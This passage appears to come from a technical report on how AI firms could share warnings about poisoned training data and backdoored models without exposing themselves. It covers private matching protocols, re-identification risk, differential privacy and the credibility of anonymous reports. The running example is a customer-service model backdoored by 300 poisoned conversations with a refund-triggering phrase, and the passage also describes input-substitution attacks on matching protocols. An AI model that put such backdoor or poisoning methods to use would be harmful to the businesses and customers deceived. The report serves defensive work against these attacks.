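| Test data | Real connection logs | Lists of up to 1,024 items | Invented internet addresses, 100,000 per member |
| Members | 33 on average | 5 to 9 | 10 |
| Time | 170 seconds on average, for the collector's part | 159 to 5,495 seconds, plus merging | Just under 2,000 seconds with a threshold of 1 or 10, longer in between |
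| Hardware | Server with 80 cores | Laptop | 8 cores |
| Who must not collude | The collector with any member, or in a slower version, with all the key holders | More than a few members | The server with all the members |

The hardware and lists differ too much for the times to show which protocol is fastest. All three protocols assume that the participants are *semi-honest*, meaning they follow the rules but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

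The rule on collusion matters most for the faster version of Arpaci and colleagues' protocol. If one member gives the collector the shared key, the collector can guess items, calculate their curves and compare them with the points it has received. Plain hashes have the same weakness. The slower version replaces the shared key with several key holders, who help members calculate their points through an oblivious pseudorandom function. The collector then learns nothing extra as long as at least one key holder doesn't collude with it, but creating the points takes about ten times as long.

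*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a variant that lets one member see which other members hold each of its matching items. This would make a joint investigation easier to arrange, but the firms involved would no longer be anonymous to that member.

AI firms can't use CANARIE's rule, because a dataset that three of them use is probably just popular. An outside address that contacts three institutions within an hour is suspicious in itself, so the institutions can enter every address they see. AI firms would have to enter only what they already suspect. Threshold matching would therefore produce no match in the original refund case, where only the fine-tuning firm has noticed the backdoor. It is more useful when several firms have weak evidence. A firm that has confirmed a problem would do better to let the others check their data against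 its list.

### Linking events without revealing the link

Sometimes a firm needs to know that two incidents are connected. Suppose C has read two reports, one about strange refunds at an online shop and one about a contributor who sent faulty data to another supplier. The fine-tuning firm has the same reports and also knows a confidential detail that links them, such as the name of the contributor's account.

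Preuveneers and Joosen handle such cases with a method they call *private graph intersection*, which treats each firm's information as a graph. Each dot is an event in the sharing software MISP, and a line joins two events that have an attribute in common. The two firms first use private set intersection to find the confidential attributes they both hold. For each resulting line, they then hash the two events' identification numbers, and they compare these hashes using private set intersection again.

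In the example, only the fine-tuning firm has the linking attribute, so this comparison would miss the link. For such links, the fine-tuning firm can put the lines between events that both firms know into a Bloom filter. C tests each pair of its own events against the filter and learns that the two reports are connected, but not why.

In simulations based on public threat feeds, comparing the lines took no more than about 0.3 seconds. Testing pairs took longer, about 7 seconds for 1,000 events and 15 seconds for 1,500, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events. This would hardly matter for an AI network with a few dozen events. A bigger obstacle is that both firms must already have recorded the same event under the same identification number. The method can therefore connect published reports but can't reveal an incident that one firm has kept to itself.

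### Encrypted counts and joint training

Firms can also learn from one another's records without looking for common items. For example, they can count how many members found poisoned data in the past year. Each member encrypts its own number with a joint public key. A computer adds the encrypted numbers, and the members together decrypt only the total.

An early system, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), could only count and add. According to Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, staff had to enter data by hand on computers with no network connection, and one firm got the format wrong, which affected the analysis. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody else can see the input. The researchers' own system takes the numbers directly from each member's MISP server, and encryption added almost nothing to the database's response time.

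The same system can train a detector on all the members' data without pooling it. Each member trains on its own records and shares only encrypted model updates. The encryption is necessary because researchers have shown that unencrypted updates can reveal the data behind them. The finished detector can also stay encrypted, so that members send it encrypted queries and get back answers that only they can read.

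Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted how serious the threat in a MISP record was, with 96 per cent accuracy whether or not encryption was used. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the predictions relied partly on what people had already concluded. Some of the most informative features were whether an analyst had finished examining the event and whether the record contained a malware hash.

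The second task was to recognise attacks that flood a website with traffic. Eight simulated members each had a share of a public dataset. When data was scarce, the jointly trained detector was clearly more accurate than those that members trained alone, and nearly as accurate as one trained on all the data in one place. With enough data, this advantage over training alone disappeared. Encrypted training took less than ten times as long as ordinary training. A member's data stays protected even if all the other members pool what they have seen, provided that they follow the protocol.

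Poisoned training data is scarce in this way, since most firms will have found a handful of examples or none. But the experiment used a simple statistical model, numerical traffic data recorded in the same format by every member, and random slices of a single dataset. AI firms would first have to agree on how to describe a poisoned conversation in numbers, and examples from a shopping assistant may not help much in recognising poison in a coding assistant. Neither experiment involved attacks on AI.

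### Near-copies of a model

All the matching protocols above find only identical items, so they miss the backdoored model once A has compressed it or B has trained it further. Preuveneers and Joosen leave partial matches to future research.

*Fuzzy private set intersection* is designed to find items that are similar but not necessarily identical. It represents each item as a list of numbers and reports a match if the distance between two lists is below a set limit. To use it for models, firms would need a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the model changes slightly, a suitable distance limit, and a protocol fast enough to compare the fingerprints.

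A fingerprint could, for example, consist of a model's scores on 20 standard test questions. Rounding the scores and then matching them exactly would miss some similar fingerprints, because scores of 44 and 46 are almost the same but round to 40 and 50. A firm could avoid this by also entering the next higher and lower rounded value for every score, but with 20 scores it would have to enter 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations for each model.

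Specialised protocols avoid listing all the combinations, but they are still far from routine use. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) describes exact matching as mature and highly efficient, but fuzzy matching as at a comparatively early stage, with efficiency problems that hinder its use. Researchers first proposed fuzzy matching in 2004 but paid it little attention until recently. The paper's listed applications include genome sequences, similar images and stolen passwords, but not AI models. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* reports that existing methods may become very slow when the distance limit is large, as it might have to be for a heavily fine-tuned model.

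Some protocols also make assumptions about the data. The one in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) requires one side's items to be sufficiently spread out. A list of models derived from the same popular base model could easily violate this requirement.

Even with a fast protocol, a match would be hard to interpret, because the model most similar to a tampered one is usually the clean original. The weights in Mir2k's files worked normally, so a fingerprint of the weights would have matched every clean copy of the same model. A fingerprint based on behaviour would not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one unless the test questions included the trigger. A fuzzy match would therefore mostly show that two models have a common ancestor. A firm might want to know that, but it would still have to run a behavioural test to find out whether its own model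 has the backdoor.

For now, firms can improve exact matching by choosing better what to hash. They can standardize spacing and capitalization in training conversations, then hash each conversation separately. They can also hash a model's chat template and each block of its weights separately, so that the weights still match if someone rewrites the template. In the refund case, exact matching finds the 300 conversations that C and the fine-tuning firm share. It doesn't help A once A has compressed its model, because A never had the conversations and every block of weights has changed. A could avoid this by keeping a hash of the model it received before compressing it.

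## What can still be learned about a firm from what it shares?

A secure matching protocol can still expose the firm that uses it. Arpaci and colleagues follow the usual definition, under which a protocol is secure if nobody learns anything beyond the intended result, but that result may be what the firm wanted to hide. Anonymous written reports can also expose a firm, because readers can often tell from the details who sent them. Firms can share information later or in less detail, but this makes it less useful to recipients. The risk of exposure is greatest in small supply chains, where firms know a lot about one another.

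### Guessing who sent a report

*Re-identification* means working out which firm an anonymised report came from. The probability that a particular firm sent it is proportional to the firm's prior chance of being the sender times how well the report fits the firm:

P(firm | report) = (prior × fit) / (sum of prior × fit over all firms)

Suppose the fine-tuning firm writes anonymously, "We tuned a model on this dataset and it has a backdoor." An outsider who considers the six firms equally likely to send a report starts with a probability of 1/6 for each. Only the fine-tuning firm and product maker C tune models on customer-service conversations, so the outsider can rule out the other four and assign these two a probability of 1/2 each. Now suppose the fine-tuning firm had an outage that week, which makes the report three times as likely to have come from it as from C. The fine-tuning firm's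 probability rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4.

In a sector-wide centre where 50 firms fit the report, each starts with a probability of 1/50. The same outage raises the fine-tuning firm's probability only to 3/52, or about 6 per cent. The table shows the effect of further clues if each is as strong as the outage and independent of the others.

| Clues that point to the sender | Two firms fit | 50 firms fit |
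|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% |
| One | 75% | 6% |
| Two | 90% | 16% |
| Three | 96% | 36% |

Firms in a supply chain also come across more clues about one another. Product maker A buys from the fine-tuning firm, so it notices when the service goes down or a new version of the model arrives unannounced. A bank seldom knows this much about another bank. Small chains, where trust is easiest to build, also offer their members the least anonymity.

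The calculation is for an outsider. Members can narrow down the sender further because they know whether they sent the report themselves. When C reads the report, it rules itself out, which leaves only the fine-tuning firm.

The assumption of equal priors also overstates anonymity. In existing networks a few members send most of the reports, so the most useful contributors are the easiest to identify. If the fine-tuning firm finds problems twice as often as C, an outsider would put the probability that it sent the report at 2/3 before hearing of the outage and 6/7 afterwards.

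A firm that reports to several networks also risks being identified by someone who compares the reports. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021), which deals with records of business processes such as hospital treatment, describes an *intersection attack*, in which several organisations release blurred records about overlapping groups of people and an attacker finds the one person who fits them all. Similarly, if one report about the backdoor fits the fine-tuning firm and C, and another about the same discovery fits the fine-tuning firm and the base-model developer, only the fine-tuning firm fits both.

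Being identified can harm a firm even if there was no attack. Huff and Li's *A Distributed Ledger for Non-Attributable Cyber Threat Intelligence Exchange* mentions a case in which a mistaken analysis of remote-access logs, connected with a failed water pump, led to a federal investigation of cyber warfare.

### Removing the details

A report can still reveal information about a firm after the firm's name is removed. In *Risks of Sharing Cyber Incident Information*, Albakri, Boiten and De Lemos (2018) judged the risk of disclosing each of the 123 fields in the incident model of STIX, the common format for threat reports. The field for the reporter's identity scored 4 out of 4 for how easily it identifies somebody. The free-text description scored 2, on the assumption that people write only what belongs there. Some fields are harmless until a reader combines them. For example, an amount and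 a currency code together give the victim's estimated loss. Nobody can check every combination of 123 fields, and the scores are expert judgements, not the results of attempts to identify anyone.

In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the redaction. They took published reports on real intrusions and inserted an invented victim's details, such as employee names, email addresses and internal network addresses. They also added phrases giving the victim's industry, size and region. Three models then chose what to remove, once when told to put the victim's privacy first and once when told to put the report's usefulness first. The results are for four reports.

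| Model | Priority | Identifiers missed (of 92) | Other values removed | Descriptive phrases removed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The last column matters most in a small supply chain, because a description of the victim can narrow six firms to two without naming anyone. When usefulness came first, the models left in at least half of these descriptions. When privacy came first, GPT-5.5 removed 50 values that identified nobody, about a third of everything it took out. Vasan and colleagues point out that some details are both revealing and useful. For example, an internal address may belong to the victim and also show the attacker's route through the network.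 The firm therefore needs a policy on which details to keep.

The experiment involved ordinary intrusions, and nobody tried to identify the victim from the redacted text. The problem it addresses is real, though, since 17 of the 18 practitioners Vasan and colleagues surveyed had difficulty keeping sensitive information out of what they share. A firm that sends its unredacted report to an outside AI provider has already disclosed it, but it can avoid this by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

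In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a model masks the details in a text about a company, and a test then checks whether the company is still recognisable. If it is, the model rewrites the text more aggressively and the test is repeated. A firm could do this before it sends a report, but passing the test might give it false confidence, because A knows about last week's outage and the model has no information about it. The model is also instructed to hide the company's industry, which in the refund case would hide what sort of data is poisoned.

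The fine-tuning firm could instead choose a vaguer description itself. The table shows A's point of view and assumes equal priors. It also assumes that the outage makes the fine-tuning firm three times as likely to be the sender as any other firm that fits the description.

| What the fine-tuning firm writes | Firms that fit | Its probability | What recipients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tuned a model on this dataset and it has a backdoor" | 2 | 75% | Nothing |
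| "This dataset contains a backdoor phrase" | 4 | 50% | Evidence that a model learned the backdoor |
| "Some customer-service data is poisoned" | 5 | 43% | The name of the dataset to check |

The second version is a reasonable compromise. The third loses most of the report's value for a gain of only seven percentage points, because A has just five other firms to suspect no matter how vague the report is.

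Delay weakens the clues. If a sharing centre releases all its reports at the end of each quarter, A can't connect the report with a particular week, and most firms will have had some outage in three months. The fine-tuning firm's probability in the first row might then fall from 75 to 50 per cent. But if the base-model developer starts training in ten days, the warning will come too late.

Enlarging the network helps hide a firm only if the new members could also have sent the report. Adding 44 online shops to the six firms wouldn't help hide the fine-tuning firm, because shops don't tune models. It would need 48 more firms that tune models on customer-service data, and there may not be that many.

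### When the correct result gives a firm away

Suppose the dataset supplier packs each order separately, so every customer's copy has its own hash. The fine-tuning firm puts the hash of its copy on an anonymous list of bad files. The supplier privately compares the list with its delivery records and gets one match, which identifies the customer that found the fault, even though the protocol has correctly kept every other item secret. If the fine-tuning firm instead hashes the 300 conversations separately, the supplier gets 300 matches but can't tell which of the three buyers listed them.

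Threshold matching can expose business relationships, because the collector in Arpaci and colleagues' protocol sees which members hold a matching item. If the fine-tuning firm, C and the base-model developer all match on the same 300 entries, the collector can guess that they share a supplier. In the slower version of the protocol, a member can act as collector. If A did so, it would learn that its supplier and its rival have the same problem.

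Comparing two results can reveal even more. Suppose the members regularly receive a list of all items that at least two of them have flagged. In March the list has 40 items. C joins, nobody else changes their entries, and in April the list has 45. C must have flagged the five new items. The network could admit several firms at once so that nobody can tell which of them flagged the new items, but C would then have to wait for the others before getting any warnings.

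Totals can also reveal sensitive information about individual firms, even if each firm's own figures stay encrypted. In an MIT master's thesis, Magrefty (2024) found this problem in SCRAM, the early system for adding up such figures. Magrefty used linear programming, a mathematical method that can find which individual values are consistent with a set of totals.

Combined figures can reveal one firm's loss to another. In a made-up example, six firms lost $10 million in total, and a second figure shows that four of them lost nothing. Firm C lost $1 million, so it knows that one other firm lost $9 million. If C has also heard that one of the others had an outage, it probably knows which firm lost the $9 million.

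Rounding the results makes such deductions harder but doesn't always prevent them. If a network publishes only whether "fewer than three" or "three or more" members found poisoned data, an increase from one to two stays hidden, but an increase from two to three just after C joins reveals C's answer as clearly as the exact numbers would.

### Adding noise with a guarantee

*Differential privacy* is a formal limit on how much a published result can depend on any one firm. The publisher adds random noise so that, for every possible result:

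P(result with the firm's data) ≤ e^ε × P(same result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. Some versions add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. *A Deployment-Oriented Privacy-Preserving CTI Framework*, by Camalan and Celiktas, uses such a version for jointly trained detectors.

With an ε of 1, the result can multiply a reader's odds that a firm's data is included, or that it isn't, by at most e, or about 2.7. This is slightly less than the outage, which tripled the odds. A reader who starts out 50 per cent sure can become at most 73 per cent sure from the result alone.

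A common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's width is the *sensitivity*, the most that one firm could change the result, divided by ε. *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, by Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, gives an example in which 100 firms each report what fraction of their computers have the latest security patch. One firm can change the average by at most 0.01, so with an ε of 1 the noise stays within about ±0.03 in 95 per cent of cases. An average of 0.50 might come out as 0.48, which is still useful.

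For six firms, the same formula gives noise of about ±0.5, so a true average of 0.5 could come out anywhere between 0 and 1. Counts are no more reliable in a group this small, because one firm can change a count by 1, which means noise of about ±3 regardless of group size. That noise hardly matters among 100 firms, but among six, a true count of two could come out as anything from −1 to 5.

The guarantee also weakens with each count the network publishes, because the values of ε add up. Five yearly counts with an ε of 1 each can together multiply the odds by up to e⁵, or about 148.

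Clark and colleagues describe another problem, the *binomial pathology*. An average of 0.5 can come from many combinations of answers, but an average of 0 reveals that every firm answered 0. Adding noise to the average doesn't help much. If none of the 100 firms had patched anything, readers could still infer from the noisy average that fewer than 3 per cent of computers had the patch. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one firm compared with the others, so it can't protect a firm from a result that makes the whole group look bad. If none of the six firms checks the data it buys, they may prefer not to produce the statistic.

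Two MIT theses explore methods better suited to small groups. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) develops an alternative called *deniable privacy* for counts that have few contributors and can tolerate little noise, and finds that it suits SCRAM. Magrefty proposes, among other things, turning questions with numerical answers into yes-or-no questions so that firms can use *randomised response*.

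In the simplest form of randomised response, each firm tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the firm tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A firm that found poisoned data then says yes three quarters of the time, and a firm that didn't says yes a quarter of the time. A yes is therefore three times as likely from a firm that found something, so it is exactly as strong a clue as the outage. But with six firms, the estimated count is typically wrong by about two, so this version is hardly more useful than Laplace noise. For six firms, publishing no counts would probably be better than publishing noisy ones.

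Noise is also no use for the most important question in the refund case, which is whether C holds the bad conversations. A deliberately unreliable answer could lead C to keep a backdoored model or retrain a clean one.

### Entering guesses

A matching protocol can't verify that a firm holds the items it enters, so a firm can enter items it doesn't hold. Arpaci and colleagues note that this *input substitution* remains possible even in protocols that protect against participants who break the rules.

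Suppose the members compare everything they train on, and C wants to copy the fine-tuning firm's training recipe. C could get free samples of eight datasets from their suppliers and add them to its own list. If some of the samples match, C learns that the firm uses those datasets.

C can learn something even if the protocol reveals only the number of matches. It could enter one sample at a time, but *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) shows that entering carefully chosen groups is more efficient. In the paper's example, an attacker has eight items and can run the protocol twice. The first run, with all eight, gives three matches. If the attacker enters four of the items in the second run, it learns the status of 0.57 items on average. If it enters only two, the average is 0.93, because a count of zero or two shows the status of both.

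*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested such attacks in three realistic scenarios and identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's list on average. In the COVID-19 contact tracing scenario, the attack found 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as a simpler attack, because it used features that made a match more likely. C could do something similar by starting with datasets about online shopping. Neither experiment used threat data, and similar figures for firms' incident lists don't seem to exist.

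The obvious countermeasure is to limit the number of runs. Jiang and colleagues mention a limit of 15 queries a day, but 135 runs would then take only nine days. If a network compared lists once a month, 135 runs would take more than eleven years. Its members would wait two weeks on average for a result, which is acceptable for vague suspicions but not for a confirmed backdoor.

Some systems reveal the number of matches only if it exceeds a minimum. This stops a firm from testing a single guess, unless it already knows enough of the other firm's items. If the minimum is ten, a firm can enter ten items it knows the other firm holds, plus one guess, and it will get an answer only if the guess is right.

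Requiring a minimum number of members to hold an item leaves a similar gap. If the minimum is three, a guess entered by A alone matches only if two other firms have the item. But if A and B agree to enter the same guess, they learn from a match that at least one other firm has it.

Adding noise to the counts would make each run less informative, but only if the other party can't avoid the noise. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a system for measuring the effect of advertising, uses differentially private noise to hide the exact number of matches. The paper warns that an attacker could defeat one such protection and learn the exact number by skipping the sampling step.

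### Who looked, when, and at how much

Metadata, or information about a message other than its content, can identify a firm before it has reported anything. Camalan and Celiktas point out that a member's lookups on a threat intelligence platform can reveal what the member is investigating and whether an incident is under way. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide the times and sizes of the requests, and many platforms also record the member's identity. If the fine-tuning firm looks up the dataset supplier nine times on a Monday and an anonymous report about the supplier arrives on Thursday, the platform's operator can easily guess who wrote it.

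*Private information retrieval* hides which entry a member looks up. The member asks one server to combine a random selection of entries, and asks a second server to combine the same selection with the wanted entry added, or removed if it was already there. The difference between the two answers is the wanted entry, and neither server can identify it unless they share the requests they received. In Camalan and Celiktas's prototype, a batch of four lookups in a list of two million entries took about 40 seconds and 16 megabytes of traffic. The prototype also makes all requests the same size and sends them at fixed intervals.

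An AI network with a few hundred reports could send every member the full list, so nobody would need to look anything up. This takes fewer resources and reveals nothing about a member's interests, but it gives everyone every indicator, including those that only a few need.

The length of a list can be just as revealing. If the fine-tuning firm's list of suspicious items grows from 12 to 312 overnight, the other party can tell that something has happened. Members can hide this by padding their lists to 1,000 entries with random values. Lists of this length are still quick to compare.

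A firm can reveal information just by taking part. In Simão's PriVeil Circle, only members whose encrypted reports have already matched may join a session, so everyone in it knows that the others have reported something similar. A firm that asks for an extra comparison also reveals that it has probably found something. The best remedy is for every member to take part on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has anything to compare. This takes some staff time and rules out urgent comparisons.

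Huff and Li propose anonymous credentials, which let a member prove that it holds a valid membership token without revealing which one. The platform then can't read the sender's name from the login, but the report's timing and details reveal as much as before.

### Warnings that can be misused

Recipients can use a file's hash only for defence, but they can also use the refund phrase to collect money.

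Larger groups make a leak more likely, though they can improve the sender's anonymity. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the phrase, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five recipients and about 39 per cent with 49. The fine-tuning firm could wait to tell anyone else until A and B have blocked the phrase, but C's customers would remain exposed in the meantime.

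Hashing a short phrase doesn't hide it, because recipients can guess it. A better option is to send everyone hashes of the 300 poisoned conversations, because the conversations are too long to guess. C and the base-model developer would find the matching conversations in their own data, read them, and notice the odd phrase they all contain. A member that doesn't hold the conversations would learn nothing it could misuse. A and B never had the training data, so the fine-tuning firm would have to give them the phrase directly. Any firm that had bought a model from C would also miss the warning unless C passed it on.

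The conversations themselves are risky to share in readable form. They reveal which dataset the firm bought and may contain real shoppers' names. Preuveneers and Joosen cite a study of 1,012 harmless PDF files uploaded to online malware scanners. Of these, 72 per cent contained several pieces of personal information. Most revealed nothing more sensitive than the author's name, but a customer-service conversation can easily contain an address and an order history.

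A behavioural test can also expose a firm. If A builds its test from real customer messages, the test reveals A's products and refund rules. The model's recorded answers might also contain passages memorised from its training data. A could write new messages that keep only the trigger phrase and check that they still set off the backdoor. But this fails if the backdoor has a second trigger that A has removed, such as A's company name.

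## How can members trust a report whose source or evidence is hidden?

An anonymous note that a dataset contains a backdoor protects the fine-tuning firm well, but product maker C can't ask the sender how it knows. If the note is false and C believes it, C may drop a sound supplier and needlessly retrain a clean model. A network can have someone vouch for the sender or send tests that recipients run themselves. Tests are usually more useful, because vouching shows only that the sender is a member, and members can be mistaken or dishonest.

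### How false reports arise

Many false reports are probably honest mistakes. A firm may mistake an ordinary model error for a backdoor, or blame a purchased dataset for a problem in its own data. Software that extracts indicators from written reports can also pick out the wrong string, such as the ID of a change in a code repository, which often has the same format as a common type of file hash.

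A dataset supplier may lie about a competitor to win its customers, and anonymity protects the liar from the consequences. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes scammers who announce major data breaches and offer stolen data that turns out to be fake or old. News media and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone has checked them. Victims rarely disclose that an attacker has poisoned a threat intelligence platform, so nobody knows how common such sabotage is.

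A saboteur can even send a true report. The rival supplier could pose as an outside contributor, add 300 poisoned conversations to the dataset and then report them. Every test would confirm the report, and only the records of who contributed what could show that the rival had planted the conversations.

An attacker who has joined the network can report clean datasets as poisoned until members stop investigating, or vouch for a poisoned one. Even a false alarm that nobody believes takes up the time of the few people who can test for backdoors. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes a similar problem for the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. They receive large numbers of automated reports that are well structured but contain no working demonstration of the flaw.

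### Machine-written fakes

Language models make false reports easy to write, and people are bad at recognising them. In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) trained a very small language model on threat reports on a single personal computer. They mixed 50 of its most realistic texts with 50 genuine ones and showed them to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals. On average, the participants classified 49.95 per cent of the texts correctly, about the same as guessing. They accepted 57 per cent of the fakes and rejected 43 per cent of the genuine texts.

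Some chatbots did much better on the same texts. GPT-4o judged 52 per cent of them correctly and Llama 4 judged 66 per cent correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 85 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 per cent. Newer models may do better still. The researchers' own detector caught all 50 fakes but also rejected 32 per cent of the genuine texts.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be of limited use to an AI network. The fine-tuning firm might use a language model to write or redact its report, and the detector would then reject a true warning. A rival could also write a false warning by hand, which the detector would accept.

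Shafee and colleagues tested software that searches social media for threat intelligence. They had GPT-4o write texts that sounded like security news but had nothing to do with security, such as an upgrade notice laid out like a vulnerability alert. A specialised classifier labelled 97 per cent of them as security-related, and GPT-4o labelled 75 per cent that way. The classifiers only had to separate security texts from others, so this is weak evidence about whether software can recognise a false claim about a real product. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, found no paper in its collection that tested whether language models adapted to security work resist fake threat intelligence.

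AI agents can also act on false information. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) wrote false technical articles about real software flaws, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They gave the articles to an agent that was working out how to exploit the flaws. The agent rejected the false claims about three well-known flaws but accepted them for seven of the eight flaws discovered after the model's training.

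Whether agents believed a claim depended on whether they could check it. They rejected an article if they had source code that contradicted it. They tended to believe claims about how other software behaves while running, which none of the agents in the study tried to test. Instructing agents to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones cut the share of false claims they adopted from 100 per cent to roughly zero in five test cases. Consulting several sources also helped, provided a correct one existed. The first report of a poisoned dataset may have no second source to compare it with, so it needs to include something recipients can check.

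### When a second report adds nothing

Suppose members test 1,000 models they already suspect, and 200 of them have been tampered with. The test flags 90 per cent of the tampered models and 5 per cent of the clean ones, or 180 tampered models and 40 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has an 82 per cent chance (180 in 220) of having been tampered with.

| Evidence | Tampered models that fit (of 200) | Clean models that fit (of 800) | Chance of tampering |
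|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Two flags from independent tests | 162 | 2 | 99% |
| Two flags from the same test | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Two flags, with an even chance that they come from the same test | 171 | 21 | 89% |
| One flag, then a pass in an independent test | 18 | 38 | 32% |

In a supply chain, two reports can easily come from the same test. The fine-tuning firm might test a model and tell A and B the result in confidence, and each might then report it anonymously. If the reports carried names, C could find out that A and B have the same supplier and ask whether they had tested the model themselves. Without names, C may treat the reports as independent and conclude that tampering is 99 per cent likely when the correct figure is 82 per cent. Threshold matching has the same weakness because it counts members, not tests, so three firms that copied the same mistaken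 list would meet a threshold of three.

Reports could include a hash of the test and of the model tested, so that recipients count identical results only once. This works if members are honest, but a dishonest member can change one character in the test to get a new hash.

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, measured how far shared errors can mislead a vote. Four detectors classified records of network traffic, and Zhang made some of them give the same wrong answer. A majority vote was always right when all four worked properly, but its accuracy fell to about 71 per cent with one corrupted detector, about 30 per cent with two, and zero with three. Small language models that read the detectors' answers were right at most 13 per cent of the time when three detectors were corrupted. When only one was corrupted, the models seldom accepted its wrong answer but often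 declined to answer. A false report could similarly delay a response even if nobody believed it.

Zhang then added an independent check that compared the raw traffic with known examples. When three detectors were corrupted, the check raised the language models' accuracy to between 84 and 88 per cent. The check was unusually good and classified every record correctly on its own. When Zhang made it less reliable, the system repeated its errors. AI firms have no comparably reliable check for backdoors.

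The percentages in the table also assume honest reporters. If one reporter in ten flags a model whether or not anyone has tampered with it, the probability of tampering is only 61 per cent after one report and 91 per cent after two from unconnected members. The probability of tampering before any report matters even more. If members test every model in a repository and one in 10,000 has been tampered with, the probability that a flagged model is one of them is 0.2 per cent after one flag and 3 per cent after two independent flags.

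How sure C needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose the backdoor would cost C 10 units. If blocking the phrase prevents this and costs 0.1, it is worthwhile if the report has at least a 1 per cent chance of being right. If changing supplier costs 5, C should be at least 50 per cent sure. This calculation leaves out the supplier's loss, so C may drop a sound supplier too readily.

### What each remedy proves

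| Remedy | What it proves | What it can't prove | Used for threat reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A centre vouches for the sender | The centre knows the sender and finds the report credible | That the centre is right | Yes, by existing sharing centres |
| Anonymous credential | Some member sent the report | That the report is true | Apparently not |
| Reproducible test | The recipient's own model misbehaves | Who caused it, or that a model that passes is safe | Common for software flaws, less so for backdoors |
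| Proof of a correct test run | A particular model gave these answers | That the test is fair | Apparently not |
| Reputation score | Other members valued the sender's earlier conduct | That this report is true | In prototypes |
| Permissioned ledger with attribute-based encryption | Who entered a report, and that nobody has changed it since | That the report is true | In a prototype |

A centre that knows the sender can examine the evidence in confidence and tell members only its conclusion. It can also notice that two anonymous reports come from the same test. But it needs staff who can test models, and members would probably believe its mistakes more readily than an unknown firm's.

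Members also need to know that a warning really comes from the centre. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends that one accountable publisher sign each release of a shared feed with a key it keeps offline, so that an attacker who breaks into the download server can't forge a release. As of April 2026, the paper identified only one such feed for attacks on language models, from the open-source tool prompt-shield, although network security has had similar feeds for years.

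### Proving membership without a name

With an *anonymous credential*, the centre signs a number that only the member knows, without seeing it. When the member sends a report, it attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets recipients verify that the sender holds such a signature without seeing the signature or the number.

One member could still pose as several by sending the same report repeatedly. To prevent this, the proof can include a tag, which the member computes by turning the incident's name into a number and raising that number to the member's secret power. With the toy arithmetic from the matching protocols, an incident with the number 4 and a secret power of 3 always give the tag 18. If the member reports that incident again, the tag is the same, so recipients count the two reports as one. The same member's tag for a different incident, with the number 9, is 16. With realistically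 large numbers, nobody can tell that the two tags belong to the same member.

Tags don't stop an attacker from joining through three separate companies, so the centre still has to check who owns each applicant. They also don't show whether two members relied on the same test. Expelling a liar is difficult too, unless the centre or a group of key holders can reveal who sent a report, and then the sender's anonymity depends on them. *TrustShare* (Ali, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the ledger software Hyperledger Fabric includes an anonymous credential system called Idemix, but no threat-sharing network seems to use it for reports.

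### Sending a test in place of evidence

The fine-tuning firm's test requests let C check the report without knowing or trusting the sender. The firm should send the requests as plain text, since a program could be malicious.

A saboteur can write a test that clean models fail. For example, if every message with the phrase also says that the courier has confirmed the parcel lost, even a clean model will reasonably approve the refunds. C should repeat the test with only the phrase removed, and run it on a model that never saw the dataset, such as the base model. If only C's model misbehaves, and only when the phrase is present, the report is probably right about the backdoor. To find out whether the dataset caused it, C still has to search its training data for the conversations.

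The dataset supplier has no model to test, so the fine-tuning firm could publish a hash of its model and a zero-knowledge proof that a model with this hash gave the reported answers. The supplier could check the proof without seeing the weights. But the firm could have added the backdoor itself before computing the hash, and the proof wouldn't show which data the model had learned it from. When a firm accuses the seller of a finished model, the seller's signature on the same hash would rule out tampering after the seller signed it.

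Creating such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A chip signs a statement of which program it ran on which model, but recipients have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Scores and ledgers

TrustShare, the system that Ali and colleagues designed, gives each member a trust score:

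T = α × D + (1 − α) × I

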